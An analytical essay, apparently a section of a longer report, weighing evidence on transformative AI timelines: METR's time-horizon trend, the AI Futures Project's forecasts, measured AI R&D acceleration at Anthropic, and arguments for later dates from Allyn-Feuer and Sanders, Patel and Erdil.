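A measure of AI ability would be a more direct guide than training computation, but in 2021 Karnofsky thought no existing measure was good enough to extrapolate. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has since produced one that many forecasters rely on.

### METR's time horizon

METR gives AI systems a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, and has skilled people do the same tasks to see how long they take. AI usually succeeds more often at the short tasks than at the long ones, so for each system METR fits a curve of the form

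p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k).

Here p is the chance that the system succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and k is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the system's 50% time horizon.

A five-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the system works, and the system still fails at some shorter tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, which implies that k is about 0.6. On the same curve, its 90% horizon would be only about seven minutes, yet it would still complete a fifth of the tasks that take a person 48 hours.

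METR then plots each leading model's horizon against its release date. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, and the slope gives the doubling time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the doubling time at about 210 days over the whole record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. More recent figures are shorter, at four months in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) and 3.6 months in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). Over two years, the horizon grows 11-fold if it doubles every 210 days and about 100-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

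By early 2026 the best models could do nearly all of METR's tasks, which made their horizons hard to measure. To find where a model's success rate falls to one half, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. It had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had only estimated how long people would take. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written after Cotra joined METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if horizons double every four months, going from the bottom of that interval to the top would take more than a year. By the spring METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

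In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Faisal, who cites the news site The Information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. In January, Cotra expected the longest horizon at the end of 2026 to be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. The comparison is loose because the tasks have changed, but progress has clearly not been slower than she expected.

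### From two working days to a working year

Suppose the longest horizon was 16 hours, or two working days, in April 2026. A working month of 160 hours is ten times as long, or 3.3 doublings. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, or 7 doublings. The last column below assumes the 80% horizon stays at about a tenth of the 50% horizon, as it was for Opus 4.5.

| Doubling time | One working month | One working year | One working year at 80% success |
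|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | May 2027 | August 2028 | Autumn 2029 |
| Seven months | March 2028 | Spring 2030 | Spring 2032 |

At the faster rate, the horizon would have reached 40 hours in September 2026, the month OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the reported working week fits the first row well.

Every date in the table is before 2036, but none of them is a date for transformative AI. To get from a one-year horizon on software tasks to TAI, a forecaster has to assume all of the following:

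- The doubling time stays the same for seven more doublings, although spending on computation can't keep growing as fast as it has.
- Success at tasks that a computer can check carries over to research whose results are slow or difficult to judge.
- Some finite horizon is long enough. Large research projects take many people several years, so AI systems would have to divide them into pieces of a year or less and put the results together.
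- Succeeding half the time is good enough, because people or other AI systems can catch the failures cheaply and try again.
- AI that can do AI research can also do most other science, or can soon produce a system that does. This includes arranging the physical experiments.
- Developers can afford to run enough copies, and nobody stops them.

Some evidence already exists on the second assumption. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's original set. He had expected it to be about four times longer and counts this among his past mistakes. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' own work, he thinks the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's set. The horizons for the two kinds of work are therefore five or six doublings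 apart, or about two years at the faster rate. Research also requires judgement, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI systems designed for them useful.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has built a model that makes many of these assumptions explicit. Its authors include Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead. The first milestone is an automated coder, which they define as AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model works as follows:

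1. Choose a measurable trend, such as METR's time horizon, and estimate the level that an automated coder would reach.
2. Convert that level into an amount of effective compute.
3. Project how fast effective compute will grow, given the growth in training computation and in research on algorithms.
4. Add the work of AI systems to that of human researchers as more coding becomes automatic. This speeds up research, so effective compute grows faster and the next improvement comes sooner.
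5. Continue past the automated coder. AI gets better at choosing which experiments to run, which the authors call research taste, until it reaches the later milestones.

The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would rather rely on alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. It is followed by top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and finally by superintelligence. A superhuman AI researcher need only be good at AI research, so it falls short of PASTA. Top-expert-dominating AI would cover all the thinking in PASTA but not necessarily the laboratory work.

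The first step was originally the weakest. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They therefore added two more ways of setting the requirement in August 2026. One uses the leading AI company's revenue, which has risen tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.

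The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's central estimates are that uplift is 2 today, that it is 20 for an automated coder, and that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

That date is sensitive to today's uplift, and the evidence on uplift conflicts. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees reported an average of 4 in April. If the other two inputs stay the same, an uplift of 4 today gives September 2027 and an uplift of 1.04 gives spring 2030.

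The horizon, revenue and uplift versions of the model gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. This agreement is weak evidence because all three versions track the same few companies and models, and the authors chose many of the inputs by judgement. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views.

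### How the authors' forecasts have moved

The table gives each author's median date for an automated coder. The model behind the December forecasts put full automation of coding about three years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
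| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the first move. METR had revised its measurements and new models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024, so Kokotajlo cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. This change in his view of what the job requires, separate from the faster trend, brings the date forward by about six months at his new doubling time, roughly a third of his total move.

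The August changes were smaller. They added the two new trends and a comparison of events with *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to 75%. Lifland's own median is still later than the model's, partly because shortages of training data could slow progress and partly because the model may contain undiscovered mistakes. He made a similar adjustment to the *AI 2027* model's date, and he thinks his later date has held up better than the model's.

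The largest change came in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest, had given only an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

Their main reason was a METR report on Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be otherwise. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. In the simulations that matched the new figure, the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The authors published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warn that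 the modelling may contain errors.

The new evidence is a good reason to expect these milestones sooner. But the model gave less than a 4% chance to what its authors believe has happened, which makes it a poor basis for a date as exact as February 2027. The authors looked for the cause of the error and reached no firm conclusion, so they don't know whether the same fault affects the filtered simulations.

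All these forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown by companies or governments. The authors adopted this assumption in August, and their earlier forecasts had been unclear about it. The unconditional probability has to allow for a slowdown. For example, if a milestone has a 60% chance of being reached by some date without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that, the unconditional probability is 45%.

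A slowdown is a real possibility. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Amodei has called for one and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed.

### Greenblatt's estimates and other reactions

Greenblatt has generally expected a slower path than Kokotajlo. Commenting on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he said his timelines were close to Lifland's, but somewhat earlier for the automated coder and later for top-expert-dominating AI, so he expected a longer gap between the two. Lifland's median for the automated coder was mid-2030. Greenblatt added that his views were not very stable.

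In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he set out what would have to happen for that prediction to come true and judged it unlikely. He has also estimated that AI makes researchers 1.7 times as productive across all AI research work. This is a much weaker claim than the November update's, which used the same number, because making researchers 1.7 times as productive speeds up progress by less than 1.7 times if they also have to wait for computation.

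Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. METR's central estimate is well above that range, which is a reason to move Greenblatt's dates earlier too.

Mowshowitz is a little more cautious than AI Futures. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Many of these people are reacting to the same METR report, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

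### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

That report is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They measured the progress of models, including unreleased ones, on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the Indian Express, the central result is that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

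METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Four fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which, added to 1, gives roughly the 1.7 that AI Futures uses. The 80% is the least certain and most important part of the calculation. A speed-up from a larger staff or one lucky discovery would not lead to a further speed-up in the way that better AI researchers would.

The acceleration itself is also uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's progress sped up by a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the data are analysed. With models from every developer included, the factor is 1.4. One possible reason for the gap is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. OpenAI's progress appears to have sped up less. Its leading models have gained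 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index, only 17% more than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said it is "hard to say exactly how much". METR, which saw more than it could publish, thought Anthropic's public August risk report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research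 group says*.

Employees' own estimates are much higher than the measured speed-up. At Anthropic, self-reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, and users of the most capable internal model now say they are about 12 times as productive as without AI. OpenAI instead asked 101 research employees what they would give up for three months to keep their advanced coding agents, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computation.

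If 60 people with the agents are worth 100 people without them, and research output is proportional to the number of people, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. If output also depends on computation, losing people reduces it less, so the agents' effect on research must be smaller. Employees who imagined going back to older agents, instead of to none, would have understated the full benefit. Even so, 1.7 is difficult to reconcile with 12, and people probably judge a trade more soberly than they judge their own productivity.

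OpenAI also tracks how often its agents complete real research work without help. Between March and the autumn of 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. If METR's curve describes these tasks too, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is nearly as fast as METR's trend, but the horizon is still about 18 times shorter than a working week, a far larger gap than the factor of two or three in Greenblatt's estimate.

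Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. He says the horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly at OpenAI between June and October than the forecasts implied. On the curve above, the 80% horizon similarly rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Two success rates are too few to determine a curve well, and OpenAI warns that employees may have given the agents different work as the agents improved. Still, Naam's argument is a good reason to add at least a year or two to forecast dates that assume a one-year horizon on METR's tasks means a one-year horizon in a laboratory.

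The agents also do some parts of research much better than others, succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 29% at building environments in which to train and test models. OpenAI's staff credit people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra. For now, AI mainly speeds up the work of carrying out human ideas.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

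AI could do all the work of AI research without causing ever faster progress. Diminishing returns could cancel the gain, and researchers of any kind need computation to test their ideas. The growth equation used earlier for Davidson's prior can show when the loop sustains itself. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, L the amount of research labour and C the computation available for experiments. Then

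growth rate of A = δ × L^α × C^(1 − α) × A^(φ − 1).

Here α is the importance of labour relative to computation, and φ again measures how far past discoveries help new ones. If AI does all the labour and C is fixed, L grows in proportion to A, because doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(α + φ − 1), so progress keeps accelerating only if α is greater than 1 − φ.

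OpenAI's survey gives a rough value for α. If losing 40% of the staff is as bad as losing 30% of the computation, then 0.6^α = 0.7^(1 − α), and α is 0.41. With the 0.85 that Davidson quotes for φ in machine-learning software, the loop sustains itself if α is above 0.15. An α of 0.41 would easily meet that threshold, and each doubling of efficiency would take about 83% as long as the one before.

But computation for experiments was growing quickly while researchers made those discoveries. An estimate that counts only researchers attributes the effect of the extra computation to them, which makes φ too high. Suppose experimental computation grew 3.6-fold a year, like the largest training runs, while algorithms became three times as efficient each year. If that pace was steady, computation alone would account for a 1 − φ of about 0.7. That is well above 0.41, so the loop would fade if computation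 were fixed.

The answer therefore depends mainly on how much past progress came from researchers and how much from their experiments. The equation leaves out some things that favour acceleration, such as AI researchers getting better at choosing experiments. But it also assumes that labour and computation can easily substitute for each other. If every idea needs a large test run, extra researchers soon have nothing to do. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis.

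Even a feedback loop that fades could have a large effect. If α is 0.41, ten times as much research labour would at first make software progress 2.6 times as fast. That could bring a milestone forward from the late 2030s to before 2036 without runaway growth.

### Why the method bears mostly on 2036

If the measured trends continue for a few more years, AI will probably automate most of AI research well before 2036. Someone who trusts the trends should give transformative AI by 2036 a much higher probability than Karnofsky's "more than 10%". If the trends stop, they provide little information about what happens afterwards. The AI Futures Project points out, in discussing its model, that computation and the number of researchers can't grow at recent rates for decades. If the time horizon stopped growing, that would not show whether the missing discovery was five or fifty years away.

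Lifland and Halstead both gave at least a 50% chance by about 2030 and spread the remaining probability over decades. In August Lifland gave a 50% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070. Halstead gave 60% by 2030, 80% by 2035 and 90% by 2050. Halstead's figures imply a hazard rate of about 13% a year in the early 2030s and less than 5% a year after 2035.

Suppose someone accepts Halstead's 80% and assigns a 50% chance that everything else TAI by 2036 requires will happen, including that nobody slows development down. The probability of TAI by 2036 is then about 40%, four times Karnofsky's minimum of 10%. Karnofsky's figures also imply a 63% chance of TAI between 2036 and 2100 if it has not arrived by 2036. If that 63% stays the same, the higher 2036 figure raises the probability of TAI by 2100 only from 67% to 78%.

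Even that increase may be too large, because failure after such fast progress should lower the chance of success later in the century. If that chance fell from 63% to 44%, the probability for 2100 would still be two thirds.

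## The case for a low or late probability

Measured trends in AI ability cover only part of what has to happen before AI transforms the economy. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) listed ten conditions, estimated a probability for each and multiplied them to get 0.4%. Karnofsky's figures imply about 22% for the same date, 1 January 2043.

Both authors have worked in AI, Ari Allyn-Feuer directing AI products at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders as an engineer at OpenAI. They wrote for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. Under their strict reading of the contest's demanding definition, AI must be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less, and firms must already be using it on a large scale.

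### Ten conditions for 2043

Each estimate in the table assumes that the conditions above it hold. The last two columns show what happens if every chance of failure falls by a quarter or a half.

| Condition | Their estimate | A quarter less doubt | Half the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| AI can learn faster than people | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 37% | 58% |
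| Good, cheap robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Chip and power production grows massively | 46% | 60% | 73% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 78% | 85% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 93% | 95% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 78% | 85% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 93% | 95% |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **2.9%** | **12%** |

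Raising all the estimates together changes the result much more than raising one. Ten conditions with a 58% chance each also give 0.4%, but at 79% each the product is 10%, and at 93% it is 50%. If only low running costs were made certain, the product would be 2.5%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to put in their own numbers and predict that few will get above 10%.

The 16% for running costs depends heavily on an estimate of the brain's computation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think a brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, roughly 300,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. They estimate that computers in 2023 were 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and would improve at most 100-fold, which leaves a 1,000-fold gap. They also give an 80% chance that AGI needs between a ten-thousandth of a brain's computation and ten thousand times as much. If this uncertainty follows a bell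 curve on a logarithmic scale, AGI has a 17% chance of needing less than a thousandth of a brain's computation, close to their 16%. With Carlsmith's estimate of the brain, the same calculation gives 79%, and the product of all ten conditions' probabilities rises to 2%.

### Objections to the multiplication

Many of the conditions are matters of degree, and success in one can make up for trouble in another. Very efficient software, for example, would cut running costs, reduce the number of chips needed and get more use out of clumsy robots. Suppose a project depends on the sum of five independent quantities, each equally likely to be above or below its average. The sum is above average half the time, but all five quantities are above average only 3% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities of the conditions treats each one as indispensable, which is much too pessimistic if they can compensate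 for one another.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their estimates already take such connections into account. They expect chip factories to be built much faster in a world on course for AGI, but they also expect more regulation and a higher risk of war. They count only disasters that would delay AGI past 2043. For example, they put the chance of a depression at 10% and the chance that it would then cause such a delay at 50%, which leaves the 95% chance of avoiding that delay shown in the table.

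This answers part of the objection. But the effect of a five-year setback depends on when AGI would otherwise arrive, and the list has no variable for that. A war could easily delay AGI past the deadline if it would otherwise come in 2041, though most wars would not if it would come in 2032. The 40% for learning has the same problem. People master most trades in under ten years, so AI that learned no faster would still have time if the algorithms existed by the early 2030s.

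Another objection is that the list omits other routes to the same result. For example, AI might automate research long before it could do every job cheaply, and then help design the robots and chips. The authors say they chose general conditions that don't assume any particular algorithm. Their one firm technical assumption is that AGI by 2043 would run on ordinary transistors. They doubt AI could speed up chip progress much, because energy efficiency is close to physical limits.

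Several of the conditions are too strict for PASTA. A laboratory would pay an automated scientist more than $25 an hour, and it wouldn't need robots that can do every manual job. Without the conditions on running costs, robots and mass production, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' own estimates give a probability of 9%. They say that an AI as intelligent as a person, able to write well-cited scientific papers but very expensive to run, would not count as transformative, though it might under Karnofsky's definition. They also think that transformative AI as they define it is rather likely by 2100, so they disagree with him mainly about what counts and how soon it will come.

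"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" concedes that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". People who are unsure about a step tend to give it a probability of roughly 60% to 90%, so a forecaster can lower the answer by dividing the same process into more steps. Someone could also list ten things that must *all* happen for AI to stay untransformative until 2043, give each 60%, and conclude that delay is almost impossible. A long list can help a forecaster find overlooked obstacles, but the product of its probabilities deserves little trust.

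### How the conditions have fared since 2023

The estimate for running costs has had the clearest test. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, cites a Redwood Research analysis of METR's software tasks. The analysis found that AI completes the tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as the tasks have become longer. The 16% estimate now looks much too low for work on a computer. Raising it to 60% and keeping the other estimates the same gives an overall probability of 1.5%.

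The 60% estimate for algorithms also looks low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders supported it with cases where AI had fallen short of expectations. After a decade of work, a simulation of a nematode with 302 neurons still could not crawl or eat. Of 31 predictions about self-driving cars, 27 had proved too optimistic and the other four were not yet due, although counting pilot taxi services would make some of the predictions true. These cases show that a promising demonstration can come long before a reliable product. They are weaker evidence about AI that now does days' worth of programming from a written request.

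Companies have shown that they will pay for chips and power. Wiblin puts AI capital spending at about $600 billion in 2026. The conditions on disasters are only slightly more likely to hold than before, because three and a half years is a small part of the period. If the risk of a derailing war were constant, getting this far without one would raise the estimated chance of avoiding it only from 70% to about 75%. The condition on regulation is now more doubtful, because the companies themselves are asking for legal limits on their pace.

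### Untidy work

Most jobs are less orderly than a programming task with a clear specification. A manager has to decide what deserves attention and may not learn for months whether the decision was right. Wiblin collected the tests of such work available as of July 2026, which range from separate assignments to running a real business.

| Test | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Well-specified tasks from 44 professions | Graders prefer the human answer to the best AI's less than 5% of the time |
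| Vending-Bench 2 | Running a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | About $10,000, against an estimated $60,000 or more for a good human player |
| AA-Briefcase | A month of office work from thousands of messy files | The best model completes everything in about 3% of tasks |
| A shop in San Francisco | Running a real business | Bank balance down from $94,000 to $64,000 in three months |
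| A café in Stockholm | Running a real business | Bank balance down from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months |

AI does extremely well on separate assignments but badly on whole jobs. The café's AI manager obtained permits and hired two baristas, but it also invented a floor plan for an official application and ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. None of these tests is very precise. AI graded the latest GDPval answers, the best strategy for the vending machine is odd, and many cafés run by people lose money too. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls benchmarks such as GDPval a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs.

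Part of the explanation is how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This works well for mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, but poorly when results take months or people can't agree on what success would look like. Cotra's concept of horizon length describes the same difficulty.

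Wiblin says that nobody outside the AI companies knows how much the skills AI learns on problems with checkable answers carry over to other work. This uncertainty is one of his main reasons for thinking that AGI could still take until the mid-2030s. AI has improved at messy work, from what he calls catastrophic failure to mere failure, but no test yet shows whether the gap between its performance on messy and well-defined work is narrowing or widening.

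Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, offer better evidence about the rate of improvement, because they had workers judge AI's output on tasks from their own kind of job. On text tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. They project that, if this continues, the success rate on most text tasks will reach 88% to 97% by 2030, at a minimally sufficient quality.

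That would be impressive for single tasks but might not be enough for a whole job. If a project needs 20 such tasks and nobody catches the mistakes, AI with an 88% success rate on each task would complete the project 8% of the time, and AI with a 97% rate would complete it 54% of the time. AI that checks its own work would do better. For now, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cites findings that AI fails at more than 95% of remote freelance projects.

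### Learning on the job

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel argues that language models don't improve with practice as employees do. He compares using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes, which wouldn't teach anyone to play. He had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast and found that a model could pick up his preferences during a session but lost them afterwards. He thought that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear.

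Kokotajlo replied that very good automated programmers would speed up research so much that discoveries otherwise expected in 2032 might come years earlier. Greenblatt thought people and AI differ only in degree, since both learn by noticing what went well and adjusting, but AI is worse at judging its own work and needs more examples. He expected AI to improve at both, and to automate AI research before it could learn from experience as efficiently as people do.

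Later events favour Greenblatt. Wiblin reports that programmers began handing whole projects to AI agents in December 2025, although he could see no progress on learning from experience. Instead, larger and better-trained models made fewer mistakes at each step. Patel may still be right about jobs that depend on knowledge of one employer built up over months, and few of the tests above last that long. Even so, his own forecasts weren't distant. He gave a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, which takes a competent manager a week.

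### Slower scaling around 2030

Patel expects AGI either this decade or after a much longer wait. Training computation has grown more than fourfold a year, and he sees no way for the supply of chips and power, or the share of GDP spent on training, to keep up after 2030. Wiblin points out that the world's available computing power is tripling every year, while the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only 20%. AI companies have been taking chips and memory that would have gone into phones, games consoles and other computers. By 2030 they will be using so much of the total that little will be left to take.

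Money could run out as well. Wiblin estimates that the industry needs about $600 billion in yearly revenue to earn a good return on spending $600 billion a year on data centres. In July he expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach an annual rate of more than $200 billion by the end of 2026. That is far short, though at recent growth rates the gap would close in only a year or two.

These limits would slow progress but not stop it. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* estimates that even if AI investment stays a fixed share of GDP, better algorithms multiply effective compute by three each year and better hardware by 1.4. Effective compute would then grow 4.2-fold a year, compared with 10.7-fold at recently measured rates, which is about 60% of the present pace on a logarithmic scale. Progress would slow further if researchers also lacked the computation to test new algorithms.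 If algorithms improved only 1.4-fold a year, growth would fall to just over a quarter of the present pace, and a time horizon that kept pace with effective compute would double every 14 months instead of every four.

Ord thinks scaling gives poor returns even before such limits apply. He told 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining error takes about a million times as much computation. If computation grows 3.6-fold a year, that increase takes 11 years. But he means error in predicting text, and small reductions in that error have accompanied large gains in what models can do. His figure shows that scaling takes a lot of computation, but it doesn't show how soon the gains will stop being useful.

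He also argued that much of the progress in 2025 came from letting models think for longer. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, published by 80,000 Hours in January 2026, attributed more than two thirds of the improvement in reasoning models to this and said companies could not repeat it without many more chips. Wiblin partly withdrew the argument in July because of Redwood Research's finding on costs. Models do think for much longer than before, but mainly because people give them bigger tasks. Because the AI costs 3% as much as a person, a company could increase thinking time another 30-fold before the two cost the same. That month, Ord still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026).

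### Adoption by firms

The diffusion gap is another source of delay, but Patel doubts that cautious managers are its main cause. He finds it hard to get these models to do ordinary human work, and he expects that firms would readily adopt better ones. Sales support his view, since Wiblin calculates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew at an annual rate of 700% over the six months before his July episode.

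Effects on employment are less clear. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found that an employment gap linked to jobs' exposure to AI was still widening in mid-2026. Interest rates and remote work don't seem to explain it, but the researchers say they can't yet tell whether AI is the cause. Adoption matters less for PASTA, unless progress depends on data and money from the wider economy.

### Erdil's median of 2045

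In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil, formerly of Epoch AI, gave a median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, and a 30% chance that it would happen within ten.

He starts from revenue because he thinks it tracks real usefulness better than benchmarks do. Jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in wages in the United States. Scaling this up to the world and allowing for fewer such jobs elsewhere gives about $20 trillion. If NVIDIA's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years.

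Erdil expects growth to slow long before then. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. He thinks the growth rate of AI revenue will most plausibly fall by about 30% with each doubling. If revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year, the whole process would take 26 years with this slowdown, compared with seven at a constant growth rate.

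He reaches a similar date by projecting the growth of computing power. If chips keep getting cheaper at the usual rate, $10 trillion a year would buy about 10^26 FLOP per second in 2045, around ten times his estimate for all human brains combined. He expects AI to need this much computing power because its advantage over people shrinks on work that people do well. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at web research.

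Erdil also doubts that AI research can accelerate sharply while the rest of the economy stays much the same. He argues that research needs real-world data as well as computation, and that many improvements in algorithms work only at a large scale. He gives about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress becomes ten times faster for several months while computation at most doubles. The speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic is far below that, which is consistent with his view so far. He does expect explosive economic growth eventually, after AI has automated much of the economy.

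Revenue figures since then are evidence against his view. In April 2025 he estimated the industry's revenue at the low tens of billions of dollars. If the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reaches $200 billion a year at the end of 2026 and then doubles annually, it will pass $20 trillion in 2033. He also expected revenue per chip to stay flat or fall, but lately revenue has grown much faster than the supply of computation.

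Erdil's threshold is also questionable. AI that costs 3% as much as a person could do $20 trillion worth of remote work for $600 billion. Erdil would answer that the 3% applies to tasks AI already does well and that the remaining tasks will cost far more. The revenue method therefore depends on how much AI will cost for work it can't yet do.

He has moved his forecasts to earlier dates before. In a 2023 dialogue with Cotra and Kokotajlo, also called *AI Timelines*, his median time until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs was 40 years, compared with 13 for Cotra and 4 for Kokotajlo. His most recent published median still seems to be 2045. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks his forecast and 14 others, and everyone on its chart who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

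Erdil is known for long timelines, but his probabilities are higher than Karnofsky's were. He gives fully automated remote work a 30% chance within ten years and 50% within twenty, or about 3.4% a year. At that rate, the chance is over 30% by 2036 and about 70% by 2060. Karnofsky gave transformative AI more than 10% and about 50% for the same years. The events differ, since remote work excludes laboratory experiments, but Erdil's forecast still doesn't support a very low probability for 2036.

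### Deliberate slowing

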